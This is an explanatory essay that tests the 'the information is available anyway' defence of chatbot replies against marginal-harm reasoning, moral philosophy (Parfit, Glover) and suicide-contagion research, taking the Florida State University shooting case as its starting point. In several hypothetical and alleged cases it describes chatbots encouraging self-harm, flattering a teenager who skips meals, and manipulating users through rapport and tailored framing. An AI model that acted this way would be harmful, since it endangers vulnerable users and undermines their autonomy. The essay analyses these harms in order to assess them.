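# When "the information is available anyway" fails as a defence of AI encouragement, companionship and persuasion

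## The argument that harmful information is available anyway

The availability argument is that giving out information does little or no harm if the person could have got it elsewhere. AI developers use it to decide which questions a chatbot should answer, and risk assessors use it to judge how much danger a new model adds. It also serves as a public defence. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of killing two people and wounding six at Florida State University a year earlier. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) quotes an emailed reply from Kate Waters, a spokeswoman for the company. She wrote that ChatGPT had given "factual responses to questions" and that anyone could have found the same material "broadly across public sources on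 the internet". In the same sentence she said that the chatbot "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity".

Another OpenAI spokesman sent reporters the same sentence in May, when a victim's widow sued (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). The company has also asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing among other things that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

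Waters said in one sentence that the facts were already public and that ChatGPT did not encourage the crime. She did not offer either claim as proof of the other, but a reader can easily take them as a single defence. The two claims are independent. For example, a friend might tell a drunk man that his car keys are on the hall table and that he seems fine to drive. The man could have found the keys himself, but the friend has still helped to put him behind the wheel.

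The two claims also need different evidence. Anyone with a search engine can check whether a fact was public, but finding out whether ChatGPT encouraged anything requires reading the conversations. The evidence in the criminal case includes more than 200 AI messages, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. Reading them one at a time may not be enough, because a message can look harmless alone and still belong to a worrying pattern across a long conversation, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledged a week after Waters's email.

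OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, distinguishes giving public facts from giving encouragement. The October 2025 version uses the example of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre (OpenAI, 2025). The model should calculate the volume if a user merely asks for it, but should refuse if the user says that he wants to build the bomb and needs to buy enough explosives. The refusal keeps nothing secret, since the formula is in any school geometry book. OpenAI's reason is that helping after someone has stated an illicit purpose would be "an implicit endorsement" of it. A reply that declines to help with the bomb but still supplies the formula also breaks the rule.

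In another example from the same document, a user who has lost his job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The model should respond to the possible suicide risk, and OpenAI counts expressing sympathy and then naming the hardware store as a violation. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a replacement for these rules, built around five values, including harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

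### The premises

Written out, the availability argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The chatbot gave a person certain facts.
2. The person could have got the same facts elsewhere.
3. Since the person could have got them elsewhere, the person would have.

Conclusion: the chatbot's reply did little or no harm.

The premises establish that the person would have *known* the same things without the chatbot. The conclusion is about *harm*. Getting from one to the other takes a further premise, which people who use the argument seldom state:

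4. Whatever harm the reply could do, it could do only through the facts.

The conclusion follows with this premise, but without it the argument shows only that one possible cause of harm would have been present anyway. Whether the hidden premise is plausible depends on what the person lacked. Someone who has resolved to make a poison but does not know how lacks information, and it makes sense to ask where else he could find it. But if someone already knows how to hurt himself and is hesitating, and a conversation ends the hesitation, it is irrelevant that websites contain the same information.

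The argument also assumes that someone who could have found the information elsewhere would have done so, which is a weak assumption even when only the facts matter. It is safest when the person already has the material. A 2025 OpenAI document lets the company's models translate or reformat restricted text that a user pastes in, on the grounds that the "incremental risk" is minimal if the user already has the content and many simpler tools could do the same job. But the same document forbids the models to give out private information about people even when it is available somewhere online, so OpenAI does not treat availability as enough for every kind of fact. A stalker who has to piece together someone's home address and phone number from several sites may give up, but a model could supply both in a single reply.

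### Marginal harm, baseline and the four channels

The argument depends on marginal harm, which is the harm that occurs with the AI's output minus the harm that would have occurred without it. The baseline is the alternative to the AI's output, which may be a web search, a forum, a friend, another chatbot or nothing.

Researchers who assess the risks of advanced AI make the same calculation under the name "marginal risk". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) begins with a scenario such as a cyberattack and estimates its likelihood without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert review. It then estimates how much the models add. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the addition in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This advice matters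 for chatbots because, as Waters told NPR, hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day. If a chatbot raised each user's chance of some grave harm by an illustrative one in a million, it would add 300 cases among 300 million users, and nobody would notice the increase by looking at a single conversation.

The answer also depends heavily on the baseline, and there is no agreed baseline. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list developers' comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. They also point to a framework by Kapoor and colleagues for measuring what openly released models add to closed models and non-AI sources. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that studies of biological or cyber misuse usually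 use internet search as the comparison, and calls judging new open models against earlier ones a "slippery slope". Each release may add little risk compared with the last while the total risk keeps rising. "Another chatbot would have said the same" is therefore a weaker defence than "the library has it". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if every company may point to its rivals, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

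A web search has another drawback as a baseline for conversations. It can match a chatbot's facts fairly well, but it can't draw on last night's conversation or respond to a confession with approval. A friend or a forum can do both, which may help or harm the user. If the realistic alternative is a forum whose members urge one another towards self-harm, a cautious chatbot may even reduce the user's risk.

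A channel is a route by which a conversation can change what someone does. This reference uses four:

- Facts: a neighbour mentions that the last train leaves at eleven, and you set off earlier than you had planned.
- Encouragement, meaning words that make someone more willing to do something, as distinct from words that tell them how: a swimmer on the high board knows perfectly well how to jump, and jumps when her friends start cheering.
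- Relationship: a runner gets up on a wet morning because his running partner is waiting at the corner. An ongoing bond can also do damage, for instance when someone comes to depend on it or withdraws from other people. Where the bond is with a chatbot, the term for this is relational harm.
- Framing, or more exactly tailored framing, which means choosing and wording content to fit what is known about one particular person: a car dealer who hears that a customer has a new baby talks about airbags, and tells the next customer about acceleration. Both go home with the same brochure.

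One reply can work through several channels at once. A little notation shows what the availability of facts does and does not settle. Let *H*(*f*, *e*, *r*, *t*) stand for the expected harm, given the facts a person has (*f*), the encouragement (*e*), the relationship (*r*) and the tailored framing (*t*). Use the subscript 1 for the conversation with the chatbot and 0 for the baseline. Then

marginal harm = *H*(*f*₁, *e*₁, *r*₁, *t*₁) − *H*(*f*₀, *e*₀, *r*₀, *t*₀).

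If the person would have had the same facts anyway, then *f*₁ = *f*₀. But the difference is sure to be zero only if the other three terms (encouragement, relationship and framing) also match the baseline or have no effect on the harm. The channels also don't simply add up, because a fact that someone has known for years and never used can become dangerous once encouragement changes what he wants to do with it.

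### Why the argument has support

The argument that harmful information is available anyway is a good one when a chatbot's answer can affect the user only through the facts it contains. Suppose someone asks which household cleaning products are unsafe to mix. Bleach labels carry a warning, and a search engine returns the rest in seconds. Most people who ask are probably curious or careful, and a few have just smelled something odd in the bathroom. The question follows no earlier conversation, the user isn't seeking approval, and a sensible answer is the same for everybody, so the chatbot adds only facts that are already easy to find. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's guidance for its model Claude, also treats this question as probably fine to answer, but advises more hesitation when the user asks for step-by-step instructions for making a dangerous gas.

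A refusal here would do very little to stop the rare person who means harm. It would delay them by half a minute, but it would also delay the person in the bathroom at a bad time and treat everyone else as a suspect. If the label has the warning, the chatbot's help adds little benefit too, but that benefit goes to nearly everyone who asks, while the added harm depends on a rare person who is both malicious and unwilling to read a label.

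The argument also supports access to knowledge more broadly. Much of chemistry, medicine and history could help somebody do harm, and a chatbot that withheld all of it would be useless to students, nurses and worried parents. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described the aim as freedom to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm. The company's 2026 statement on community safety applies this to violence. It says that people ask neutral questions about violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons, and that OpenAI wants its models to discuss the subject while leaving out operational detail.

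Subtracting what is already available also helps safety teams focus on what a model adds, such as patient help with a failed laboratory procedure that no web page explains. A team that counted every dangerous fact a model can repeat would spend most of its time on facts already published in reference works. This is a reason to keep the idea of marginal harm and to apply it in full. An assessor who compares only facts will conclude that a warm, persistent and attentive chatbot adds nothing, because they never measured those qualities.

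Measuring those effects takes several kinds of evidence. Research on suicide contagion, a rise in suicides after exposure to another suicide or to reports of one, can show whether the way people tell a story affects deaths across a population, though the storytellers are mostly journalists and film-makers. Persuasion experiments can give groups the same information in different ways, so that a difference in outcome comes from the delivery, but they can safely measure mostly opinions and minor choices. Experiments on companionship and flattery can test whether a bond with a chatbot, or its steady agreement, changes loneliness, dependence or judgement. Usage data and chat logs give an idea of how common such conversations are, but they cannot show what the same people would have done without them. Court cases offer the closest view of individual conversations, but each side selects and disputes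 the records. Harm assessments by developers and regulators show which channels they count.

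## When the argument holds and when it fails

Suppose an assessor had good figures for every channel. A short formula would combine them:

M = Σ (1 − *s*) × Δ

The marginal harm, M, is the sum of (1 − *s*) × Δ across all channels. For each channel, Δ is the channel's effect on risk and *s* is the share of people who would have met an equivalent elsewhere, so 1 − *s* is the share who would have gone without.

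The availability argument amounts to the claim that *s* is close to 1. This is often true for facts, which then contribute almost nothing to M, however dangerous they are. But each channel has its own *s*, so a high value for facts doesn't imply a high value for the others.

Suppose a chatbot talks to 1,000 people in distress. The facts in its replies add two harms, and its encouragement adds another two. Ninety per cent of these people would have found the facts anyway, but only 5% would have received the same encouragement elsewhere.

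- Facts: (1 − 0.90) × 2 = 0.2
- Encouragement: (1 − 0.05) × 2 = 1.9

The marginal harm is 2.1 per 1,000. An assessor who checks only whether the facts were public will report 0.2 and miss about nine-tenths of the harm. Facts and encouragement are equally dangerous in this example and differ only in how easily people could have got them from someone else.

The share *s* also has to describe the people at risk. People who ask about a poison out of curiosity are a poor guide to the few who are in danger. If only half of the people at risk would have found the facts, providing them adds 1.0 harm per 1,000 rather than 0.2, even if nearly everyone else already knew them.

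Δ can also be negative. Suppose the facts stay the same, but a supportive reply replaces the encouragement and prevents three harms per 1,000. If, as before, 5% would have found equally good support elsewhere, the support contributes (1 − 0.05) × (−3) = −2.85, and M is −2.65. This conversation prevents harm overall despite containing the same dangerous facts, so a developer who blocked it entirely would make things worse, though offering the support without the facts would be slightly better.

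### When the channels interact

Adding up the channels' effects gives the right answer only if each channel has the same effect regardless of the others. The effect of encouragement often depends on the other channels. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, shows the extra harms per 1,000 people in four situations.

| | No encouragement | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the facts | 0 | 2 |
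| Knows the facts | 2 | 10 |

Facts alone still add two harms and encouragement alone still adds two, but together they add ten. If the shares are the same as before, and people who would have found the facts are no more likely than others to have met encouragement, the 1,000 people would have suffered an average of 2.17 extra harms without the chatbot. With it, they all have both the facts and the encouragement, and suffer ten extra harms. The marginal harm is therefore 7.83, almost four times what the formula gives.

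If the chatbot supplies encouragement but no facts, it adds 1.9 harms per 1,000 when nobody already knows the facts and about 7.0 when 90% of people do. In a case like this, wide availability makes the encouragement more dangerous, so a user's existing knowledge is a reason for greater care.

Facts can also weaken encouragement. A climber whose friends are urging him on may turn back when he learns how many people have fallen from the same ledge. To find out whether facts strengthen or weaken encouragement, an assessor has to study the two together.

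### Measuring the wrong thing

The simplest mistake is to assess only the information a chatbot gives when the harm may come from something else, such as its encouragement. If a chatbot praises a teenager with an eating disorder for skipping dinner, confirming every calorie figure in the conversation would not show how the praise affects the teenager.

People who use the availability argument also tend to confuse availability with access at that moment. The share *s* counts people who would have met an equivalent, but for a short-lived impulse it should count only those who would have met it before the impulse passed. In the invented example, suppose 90% would have found the facts eventually but only 40% that same evening. If the danger lasts for the evening, the facts add (1 − 0.40) × 2 = 1.2 harms per 1,000, which is six times the earlier figure. For someone who has been planning a crime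 for months, a delay of an evening matters much less, so eventual availability is the better measure and the argument is stronger than it is for a person in a sudden crisis.

It is also a mistake to accept a substitute that isn't equivalent. Two sources are equivalent here if they have the same effect on risk, which similar wording does not guarantee. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, gave several reasons to expect chatbots to differ from static text in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. A chatbot can adjust its approach in real time to what the user says, a long conversation allows persuasion in steps too small to notice, and nobody reviews most of these exchanges. A leaflet has none of these features, which is a reason to measure Δ separately for chatbots, though only experiments can show how large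 it is.

When substitutes vary in strength, the assessor can subtract the average effect of the alternatives from the chatbot's effect. Suppose the chatbot's encouragement adds two harms per 1,000 people. Without the chatbot, 5% of people would have encountered equally strong encouragement, 30% would have talked to a friend whose advice prevents two harms per 1,000, and the rest would have talked to nobody. The average effect of these alternatives is 0.05 × 2 + 0.30 × (−2) = −0.5, so the marginal harm is 2 − (−0.5) = 2.5 per 1,000. This is higher than the two per 1,000 from the encouragement itself because the chatbot also replaced some conversations with friends that would have prevented harm.

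### When every provider points to the others

In July 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, defended the country's arms exports by saying that without them "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* uses the remark to illustrate a common excuse. Chatbot companies can make the same excuse about one another, but the argument is then circular because each company uses the others' conduct as the baseline for judging its own.

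Suppose two companies run chatbots that encourage self-harm equally often, and any user who left one would open the other. For each company, *s* is 1, so its marginal harm is zero. Yet the encouragement adds two harms per 1,000 users, and those harms would disappear if both companies changed their products. As more companies join the market, it becomes easier for each to argue that its users would get the same encouragement elsewhere.

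The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit analysed this structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He began with a definition of harm that matches the one behind M: an act harms people if they would have suffered less harm had the agent acted differently. He then imagined that X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and that either bullet alone would have killed him. Philosophers call such a death overdetermined, because more than one cause was enough to produce it. Neither man made a difference, given what the other did, so by this definition neither harmed him. Someone who looked only at single acts would have to conclude that neither did anything wrong.

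Parfit thought that conclusion absurd. He kept the definition but added that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That group includes X and Y but not a bystander who could also have acted differently. On this view the two chatbot companies together harm their users, even though neither could have changed anything by withdrawing alone.

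Parfit later changed his mind about the explanation. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that the mistake had been his, and that there was never any need to appeal to what a group does together. He reasoned instead about each person's choice under uncertainty. In an overdetermined case, holding back cannot make the outcome worse, and it will make the outcome better if enough others hold back too. Even the slightest chance that they will is therefore a sufficient reason to hold back. A man who shoots without knowing about the other gunman also acts wrongly, since he has every reason to believe that his shot will kill. If the two men agreed beforehand, each did wrong at that earlier stage by making it more likely that the other would fire.

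This later argument applies well to companies because it does not hold one firm responsible for another's product. If a company stops its chatbot from encouraging self-harm, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a competitor will follow, the company can expect to prevent 0.2 harms per 1,000 users, even in a market where every company currently behaves badly. A company also seldom knows that a particular user would have got the same encouragement from a competitor.

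As Parfit himself said, the argument holds only if holding back has no downside. If it has one and nobody else follows, the outcome is slightly worse than before. When a company withholds ordinary chemistry, every student who asks loses something useful, and other publishers will almost certainly go on printing it. But stopping a chatbot from encouraging self-harm takes nothing of value from anybody, so the circular baseline is a much weaker excuse for encouragement than for facts.

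The chatbots also differ from the two gunmen in that both gunmen fired, whereas only one chatbot spoke to any given user and the other merely would have. Lawyers and philosophers call the chatbot case pre-emption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Causation in the Law*, reports that Anglo-American law holds people liable for a sufficient cause that pre-empts another, but not for the one it pre-empted. "Someone else would have done it" is therefore relevant to how much difference an act made, but it doesn't show that the act was not the cause.

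### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, used this excuse as the title of a 1975 essay. The authorised Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), discusses a scientist who accepts a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the research should not happen but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover saw that this excuse, if sound, would justify almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since somebody else will always be willing to do it. He also thought the excuse surprisingly hard to refute, at least for people who judge acts by their consequences.

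Glover was not satisfied with the familiar answer of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he observed that a full description of the act has to include that a replacement is waiting. We then have to ask what would happen if every scientist accepted such a job *when an equally good scientist would otherwise take it*, and the answer is again that nothing would change. If we leave out the replacement, the test can lead to noble gestures with terrible results. For example, a country that ignored how its enemies would react might disarm alone and be destroyed.

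Glover found more promise in the side effects of refusing. The scientist could do something useful with his time, while his replacement might not have done so if he had been the one to turn the job down. A refusal on principle may also make weapons research less respectable among the scientist's colleagues, and it lets him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects like these sometimes grow through what Glover called spirals, as when a currency loses a few buyers and others then lose confidence and stop buying too.

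Glover admitted that side effects are not always decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job might do more good by taking the post. He contrasted ordinary people with someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell, whose dissent could matter a great deal. A company with hundreds of millions of users is closer to Russell than to the obscure scientist, because competitors study its products and users learn from them what to expect of a chatbot. A hobbyist who runs a small model for a dozen friends can more plausibly claim to make no difference.

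Many people would say that the scientist should refuse whatever the consequences. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world but not through him. He admired people who live by it but doubted that it was a sound rule, since one person's refusal to take part in a wrong may leave others worse off. The same doubt applies to chatbots. A developer whose chatbot ends every conversation about suicide may keep the company free of blame, but some users will then go somewhere that treats them worse.

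Philosophers still disagree about these cases. *My Emissions Make No Difference* (2011), an article on climate change, concludes that the no-difference argument is correct in typical cases, with important qualifications. The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's appeal to groups and holds that people's intentions determine whether they act wrongly. That view would be lenient towards a company that meant no harm, but it doesn't change how many people are hurt.

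Glover also addressed the excuse that an effect is too small to count. In his example, a hundred armed bandits enter a village and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one of the hundred beans in every villager's bowl. No single bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover's principle of divisibility assigns each bandit a hundredth of the total harm. Small harms can add up in the same way when a reviewer approves the messages in a long conversation one by one.

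### Reasons and opportunities

So far the formula has applied to facts and encouragement in the same way, with only the numbers differing. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), thought that people draw finer distinctions in their ordinary judgements about causes. According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), they especially wanted to distinguish the factors that count as causes for legal responsibility from other factors without which an event would not have happened.

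An important distinction in how people influence one another is between giving someone an opportunity and giving him a reason. A shopkeeper who leaves the till open gives a thief an opportunity, while a friend who persuades the thief that the shopkeeper cheated him and deserves to lose the money gives him a reason. Honoré returned to such cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005), where he listed advising, encouraging, helping, deceiving and providing opportunities among the ways people can become responsible for what others do. He noted that we naturally say a deceiver *caused* the other person's act, but hesitate to say so of weaker kinds of influence.

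The distinction helps explain why availability matters so much for facts. An opportunity is easy to replace, since one open till is as good as another, but the effect of a reason depends much more on who offers it and how. The thief may ignore a stranger who speaks badly of the shopkeeper but believe a friend who says the same thing.

The line between information and encouragement isn't perfectly clean, because a fact can also give someone a reason to act. A man who learns which neighbour informed on his brother gains a motive as well as a name. An assessor therefore has to ask how a sentence affected the person who read it, because a reply that looks like plain information may count partly as encouragement.

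Honoré raised another difficulty, which affects M directly. The usual test of a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. But people weigh many reasons when they decide, and often nobody can tell whether they would have decided differently without one of them. Honoré thought that advice could contribute to a decision even then. This makes it hard to say what a chatbot did to one particular user, but it is a less serious problem when estimating effects across a population. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to receive encouragement or not, the difference between the groups gives the average effect, even though nobody knows whose mind the encouragement changed.

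### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

M measures what happens to people after the conversation, but El-Sayed and colleagues argue that persuasion can also do harm during it. They distinguish rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to weaken a person's control over a decision. An outcome harm is a bad result of being persuaded, while a process harm is the damage that manipulation does to someone's autonomy or ability to reason, whatever the result.

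Process harm and outcome harm, in El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, can each occur without the other. If a chatbot gives someone honest arguments for a healthier diet and the person goes on to develop an eating disorder, that is an outcome harm with no process harm. A chatbot that frightens a user into flossing with invented stories about tooth loss does process harm, even if the user's gums become healthier.

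Encouragement and tailored framing are not always manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent process harm in personalisation. Someone with a history of burnout may deserve to hear different reasons for taking a holiday than someone who has just started a job. But personalisation makes manipulation more effective, for example when a chatbot uses fear on an anxious person. El-Sayed and colleagues worry more about rapport, because it makes people receptive to good and bad arguments alike. They also hold that AI systems have no emotions or bonds, so friendly behaviour that suggests otherwise always risks deceiving the user.

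They give practical reasons for monitoring the process of persuasion. Outcomes vary from person to person. Persuading people to count calories helps some of them reach a healthy weight but endangers those already underweight. It may be easier to agree that a message is manipulative than to predict how it will affect a million different readers. Manipulation also tends to lead to bad outcomes because it makes a well-informed choice less likely. They based this conceptual argument on earlier literature and workshops with academics, and it does not show how often chatbots manipulate people or how much harm follows.

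Process harm weakens the availability argument in one respect. Finding the same facts in a library does not involve manipulation, so the library is not equivalent to a manipulative conversation. Another chatbot, however, might have manipulated the user just as badly. If loss of autonomy is a bad effect like any other, an assessor can give it its own Δ and *s*, and it may cancel out. If manipulation wrongs the person, it does not cancel, just as a pickpocket is not excused because someone else would have stolen the wallet. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the common view that manipulation is wrong in itself, though other considerations can outweigh that wrong. It is therefore safer to report process harm separately than to include it in a single figure for M.

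### Replies from defenders of the argument

A defender of the availability argument can answer that encouragement isn't scarce either. People find it in forums, among friends and from other chatbots, so the example's figure of 5% may be far too low. That is a fair challenge to the number, but the objection still holds. If half the users would have met equally effective encouragement elsewhere, the marginal harm from encouragement is still 1.0 per 1,000, five times the figure for facts. To reduce it to 0.2, the defender would have to show that 90% of the people at risk would have met encouragement just as strong before the danger passed. The marginal harm rises again if some users would otherwise have talked to someone sensible. If the alternative is another company's chatbot, the baseline is also circular. The reply therefore succeeds only where there is evidence for the new baseline.

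Another reply is that the user still chooses. Adults are entitled to hear arguments and make up their own minds, and a company that treats every user as incapable of this shows them little respect. The reply is strong when a chatbot supplies only facts, because the motive was the user's own. It is weaker when the chatbot encourages the user. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a later person's act breaks the chain of causation only if he is a responsible agent (not, for instance, very young or very drunk) and acts independently of any motive the first person supplied. Someone who acts on encouragement has taken part of his motive from it.

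In any case, the reply doesn't change M, because M counts harms regardless of who is to blame. If encouragement leads two more people in every thousand to injure themselves, those injuries count towards M even if each person chose freely. A developer may still decide that open discussion is worth some risk. That would be a reason to accept the marginal harm, and it would have to apply to encouragement as well as to facts.

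The strongest reply is that a bad answer may displace a worse one. Parfit described a supporting case in which X has tricked him into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life, but only in a way that will also kill Parfit immediately and painlessly. Parfit concluded that Y should do it, because it is no worse for him and saves someone else, and that X is the real murderer. It is not an evasion to compare an answer with the alternative when that alternative is fixed and really is worse.

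Suppose a user would otherwise have gone to a forum that adds five harms per 1,000 people like him, and the chatbot's poor reply adds only two. The marginal harm is −3, so the user is better off with the chatbot. If the figures are right, this defeats the claim that the conversation did harm, but not the claim that the chatbot should have answered better. It could have given a supportive reply that prevents three harms per 1,000, which has a marginal harm of −8 compared with the forum. The poor reply therefore left five avoidable harms per 1,000. A forum is a reasonable baseline for deciding whether the chatbot should exist, but choosing between two replies requires comparing them with each other.

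Parfit made a similar point about doing good. Suppose a rescuer can save either J's life or K's arm. Someone else will certainly save J if the rescuer does not, but nobody else can save K's arm, so the rescuer should save the arm. Facts available everywhere are like J's life, because the user will get them whatever the chatbot does. But if nobody else is awake to talk him out of using them, only the chatbot can give that help.

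## Studies of suicide reporting and imitation

Newspaper readers already know that some people die by suicide, so learning that fact would not explain a rise in suicides if one followed a newspaper report. Researchers have looked for this kind of suicide contagion for more than fifty years. They also call it the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774). Contemporaries blamed the novel for deaths among young men, and some countries banned it.

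The Papageno effect is a protective effect of stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who wants to die because he fears he has lost the woman he loves, until three boys remind him of other ways to cope. If both this effect and the imitation effect are real, two articles about suicide can push readers in opposite directions, even if all the information in them is available elsewhere.

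### Inferring contagion from death records

Researchers cannot randomly assign news stories to towns, so they work from death records, usually with an interrupted time series design. They count suicides per day, week or month over several years and fit a model to the counts from before the story appeared. A good model accounts for the long-term trend, seasonal variation and the tendency of each count to resemble the previous one. The researchers then use the model to forecast suicides after the story and compare the forecast with the number that occurred.

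The forecast is the baseline, so an error in it can look like contagion. If monthly suicides have risen steadily from 100 to 110 over ten months and the trend continues, there will be 111 the next month. An analyst who instead expects the average of those months, 105, will find six extra deaths even if no newspaper has reported on suicide.

Comparison groups help prevent some of these errors. If a story causes deaths, the rise should be largest where most people read it. Phillips (1974), in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide*, looked for this pattern in British and American records from 1947 to 1968. Suicides rose immediately after newspapers publicised a suicide story. The rise was larger when the story received more publicity, and it occurred mainly in the area where the story appeared.

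A rise in suicides after a story can still have another cause. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984) extended Phillips's data to 1977 and again found more suicides after stories about prominent people, but suggested that the business cycle might explain the rise. A recession could lead both a well-known financier and many unknown people to take their own lives, and his death could come first without causing theirs. Phillips's geographical comparison answers part of this objection, because a national recession would not raise suicides mainly where one newspaper circulates.

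Daniel Romer, who studies the media at the University of Pennsylvania, described what makes evidence of imitation convincing in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020). A rise in suicide or self-harm should coincide with the story, occur among people who resemble the person in it and, if possible, involve a similar method. He gave the example of a television drama in which a young man harmed himself. Two weeks later, hospitals were admitting more people of about the character's age who had used a similar method, which a recession would not explain.

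Even convincing evidence of imitation comes from data on whole populations. A death record doesn't show whether the person had seen the story, so the rise may have occurred among people who never saw it. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group data is known as the ecological fallacy.

### The size of the effect

Thomas Niederkrotenthaler of the Medical University of Vienna has led much of the recent research. His 2020 paper with Braun and colleagues, *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, combined studies that compared suicides before and after non-fictional reports, with a follow-up of two months or less. It included 31 such studies, none with a low risk of bias, and based its main results on the 20 with a moderate risk.

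The next table gives these results as rate ratios. A ratio of 1.13 means 13% more suicides than expected, and the 95% interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Media reports | Outcome | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's death by suicide | All suicides | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 14 |
| A celebrity's death, with the method | Suicides by the same method | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 11 |
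| Suicide in general, per extra article | All suicides | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 5 |

General reporting showed no clear effect, which supports the view that the subject itself is safe to discuss. But this ratio is for one extra article, typically with one day of follow-up, whereas the celebrity studies compared the weeks after a famous death with ordinary times. If the effect of each article compounded, ten extra articles would multiply suicides by about 1.02, with a range from 0.97 to 1.08, which is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one. General reporting also includes articles about research, prevention and recovery, and none of the studies separated good coverage from bad.

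The celebrity result has weaknesses too. The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain, partly because they covered different kinds of celebrity. Suicides rose by 17% after the deaths of entertainers and by 8% after those of other public figures. Studies that found little or no effect also seemed to be missing from the literature, so 13% may be too high. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added the studies at serious risk of bias, the estimate fell to 10% (6% to 14%). It also fell to 10% when they instead kept only one of three studies about the same actor.

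Reviewers differ in how much they infer from this literature. *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012) reviewed 56 articles and warned of reporting bias. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers and concluded that most of them pointed to a causal link. The 2020 meta-analysis was more cautious because before-and-after comparisons cannot establish cause.

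The average person's risk rises very little. An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies, which the 2020 team cited, found 2.6 more suicides per million people (0.9 to 4.3) in the month after reports of a celebrity's suicide. In a country of 60 million people, that would mean about 156 more deaths.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues proposed three mechanisms for imitation, only the last of which depends on practical facts. Readers may identify with the person who died, come to see suicide as an acceptable way to deal with trouble (normalisation), or choose a method because they have just read about it.

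A rough calculation suggests that those facts do not explain the whole 13% rise. If the celebrity's method normally accounts for a quarter of all suicides, a 30% rise in suicides by that method would raise the total by 7.5%, and the rest of the increase would have to come from people who used other methods. The celebrity's method could explain the whole rise only if it normally accounted for about 43% of suicides. Some methods are that common in some countries, and the two estimates come from partly different studies, so the calculation is only a guide. But it fits the researchers' view that the effect goes beyond knowledge of the method.

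### Stories of death and stories of coping

In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) tested whether the way newspapers report suicide affects the suicide rate. They collected 497 articles about suicide that Austria's 11 largest newspapers published in the first half of 2005, and coded their content with a checklist based on 15 sets of reporting guidelines. For the region where each newspaper had most of its readers, they compared the suicide rate in the week from publication with the rate in an earlier week, which ended eight days before the article appeared. They left this gap in case television or the internet had reported the event first.

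Only 26 articles focused on someone who had considered suicide without attempting it, including one about the singer Tom Jones, who had thought of suicide before his first hit record. Compared with other articles, these 26 preceded a fall of 0.15 suicides per 100,000 people (0.03 to 0.27), after the researchers allowed for the newspaper, the month and other features of the coverage. Articles that repeated public myths about suicide preceded a rise of 0.20 per 100,000 (0.03 to 0.37), though there were only 11 of them.

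Suicides rose after some kinds of factual article. The researchers sorted the articles statistically into four classes, and suicides increased after those that focused on epidemiological facts and those that focused on expert opinion. In a simple comparison, suicides also rose after articles that gave contact details for a support service. The researchers attributed this to journalists often mixing useful information with talk of a suicide "epidemic" or worsening social problems. Alternatively, editors may commission articles on statistics and prevention when suicides are already increasing.

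One result in the 2010 study favours the availability argument. The 107 articles that described the act step by step showed no clear link with later deaths. But all these findings are tentative. The researchers tested more than forty features, so a few would have looked important by chance. Articles that appeared in the same region in the same week also share one outcome, so the 497 articles provide much less evidence than 497 separate events would.

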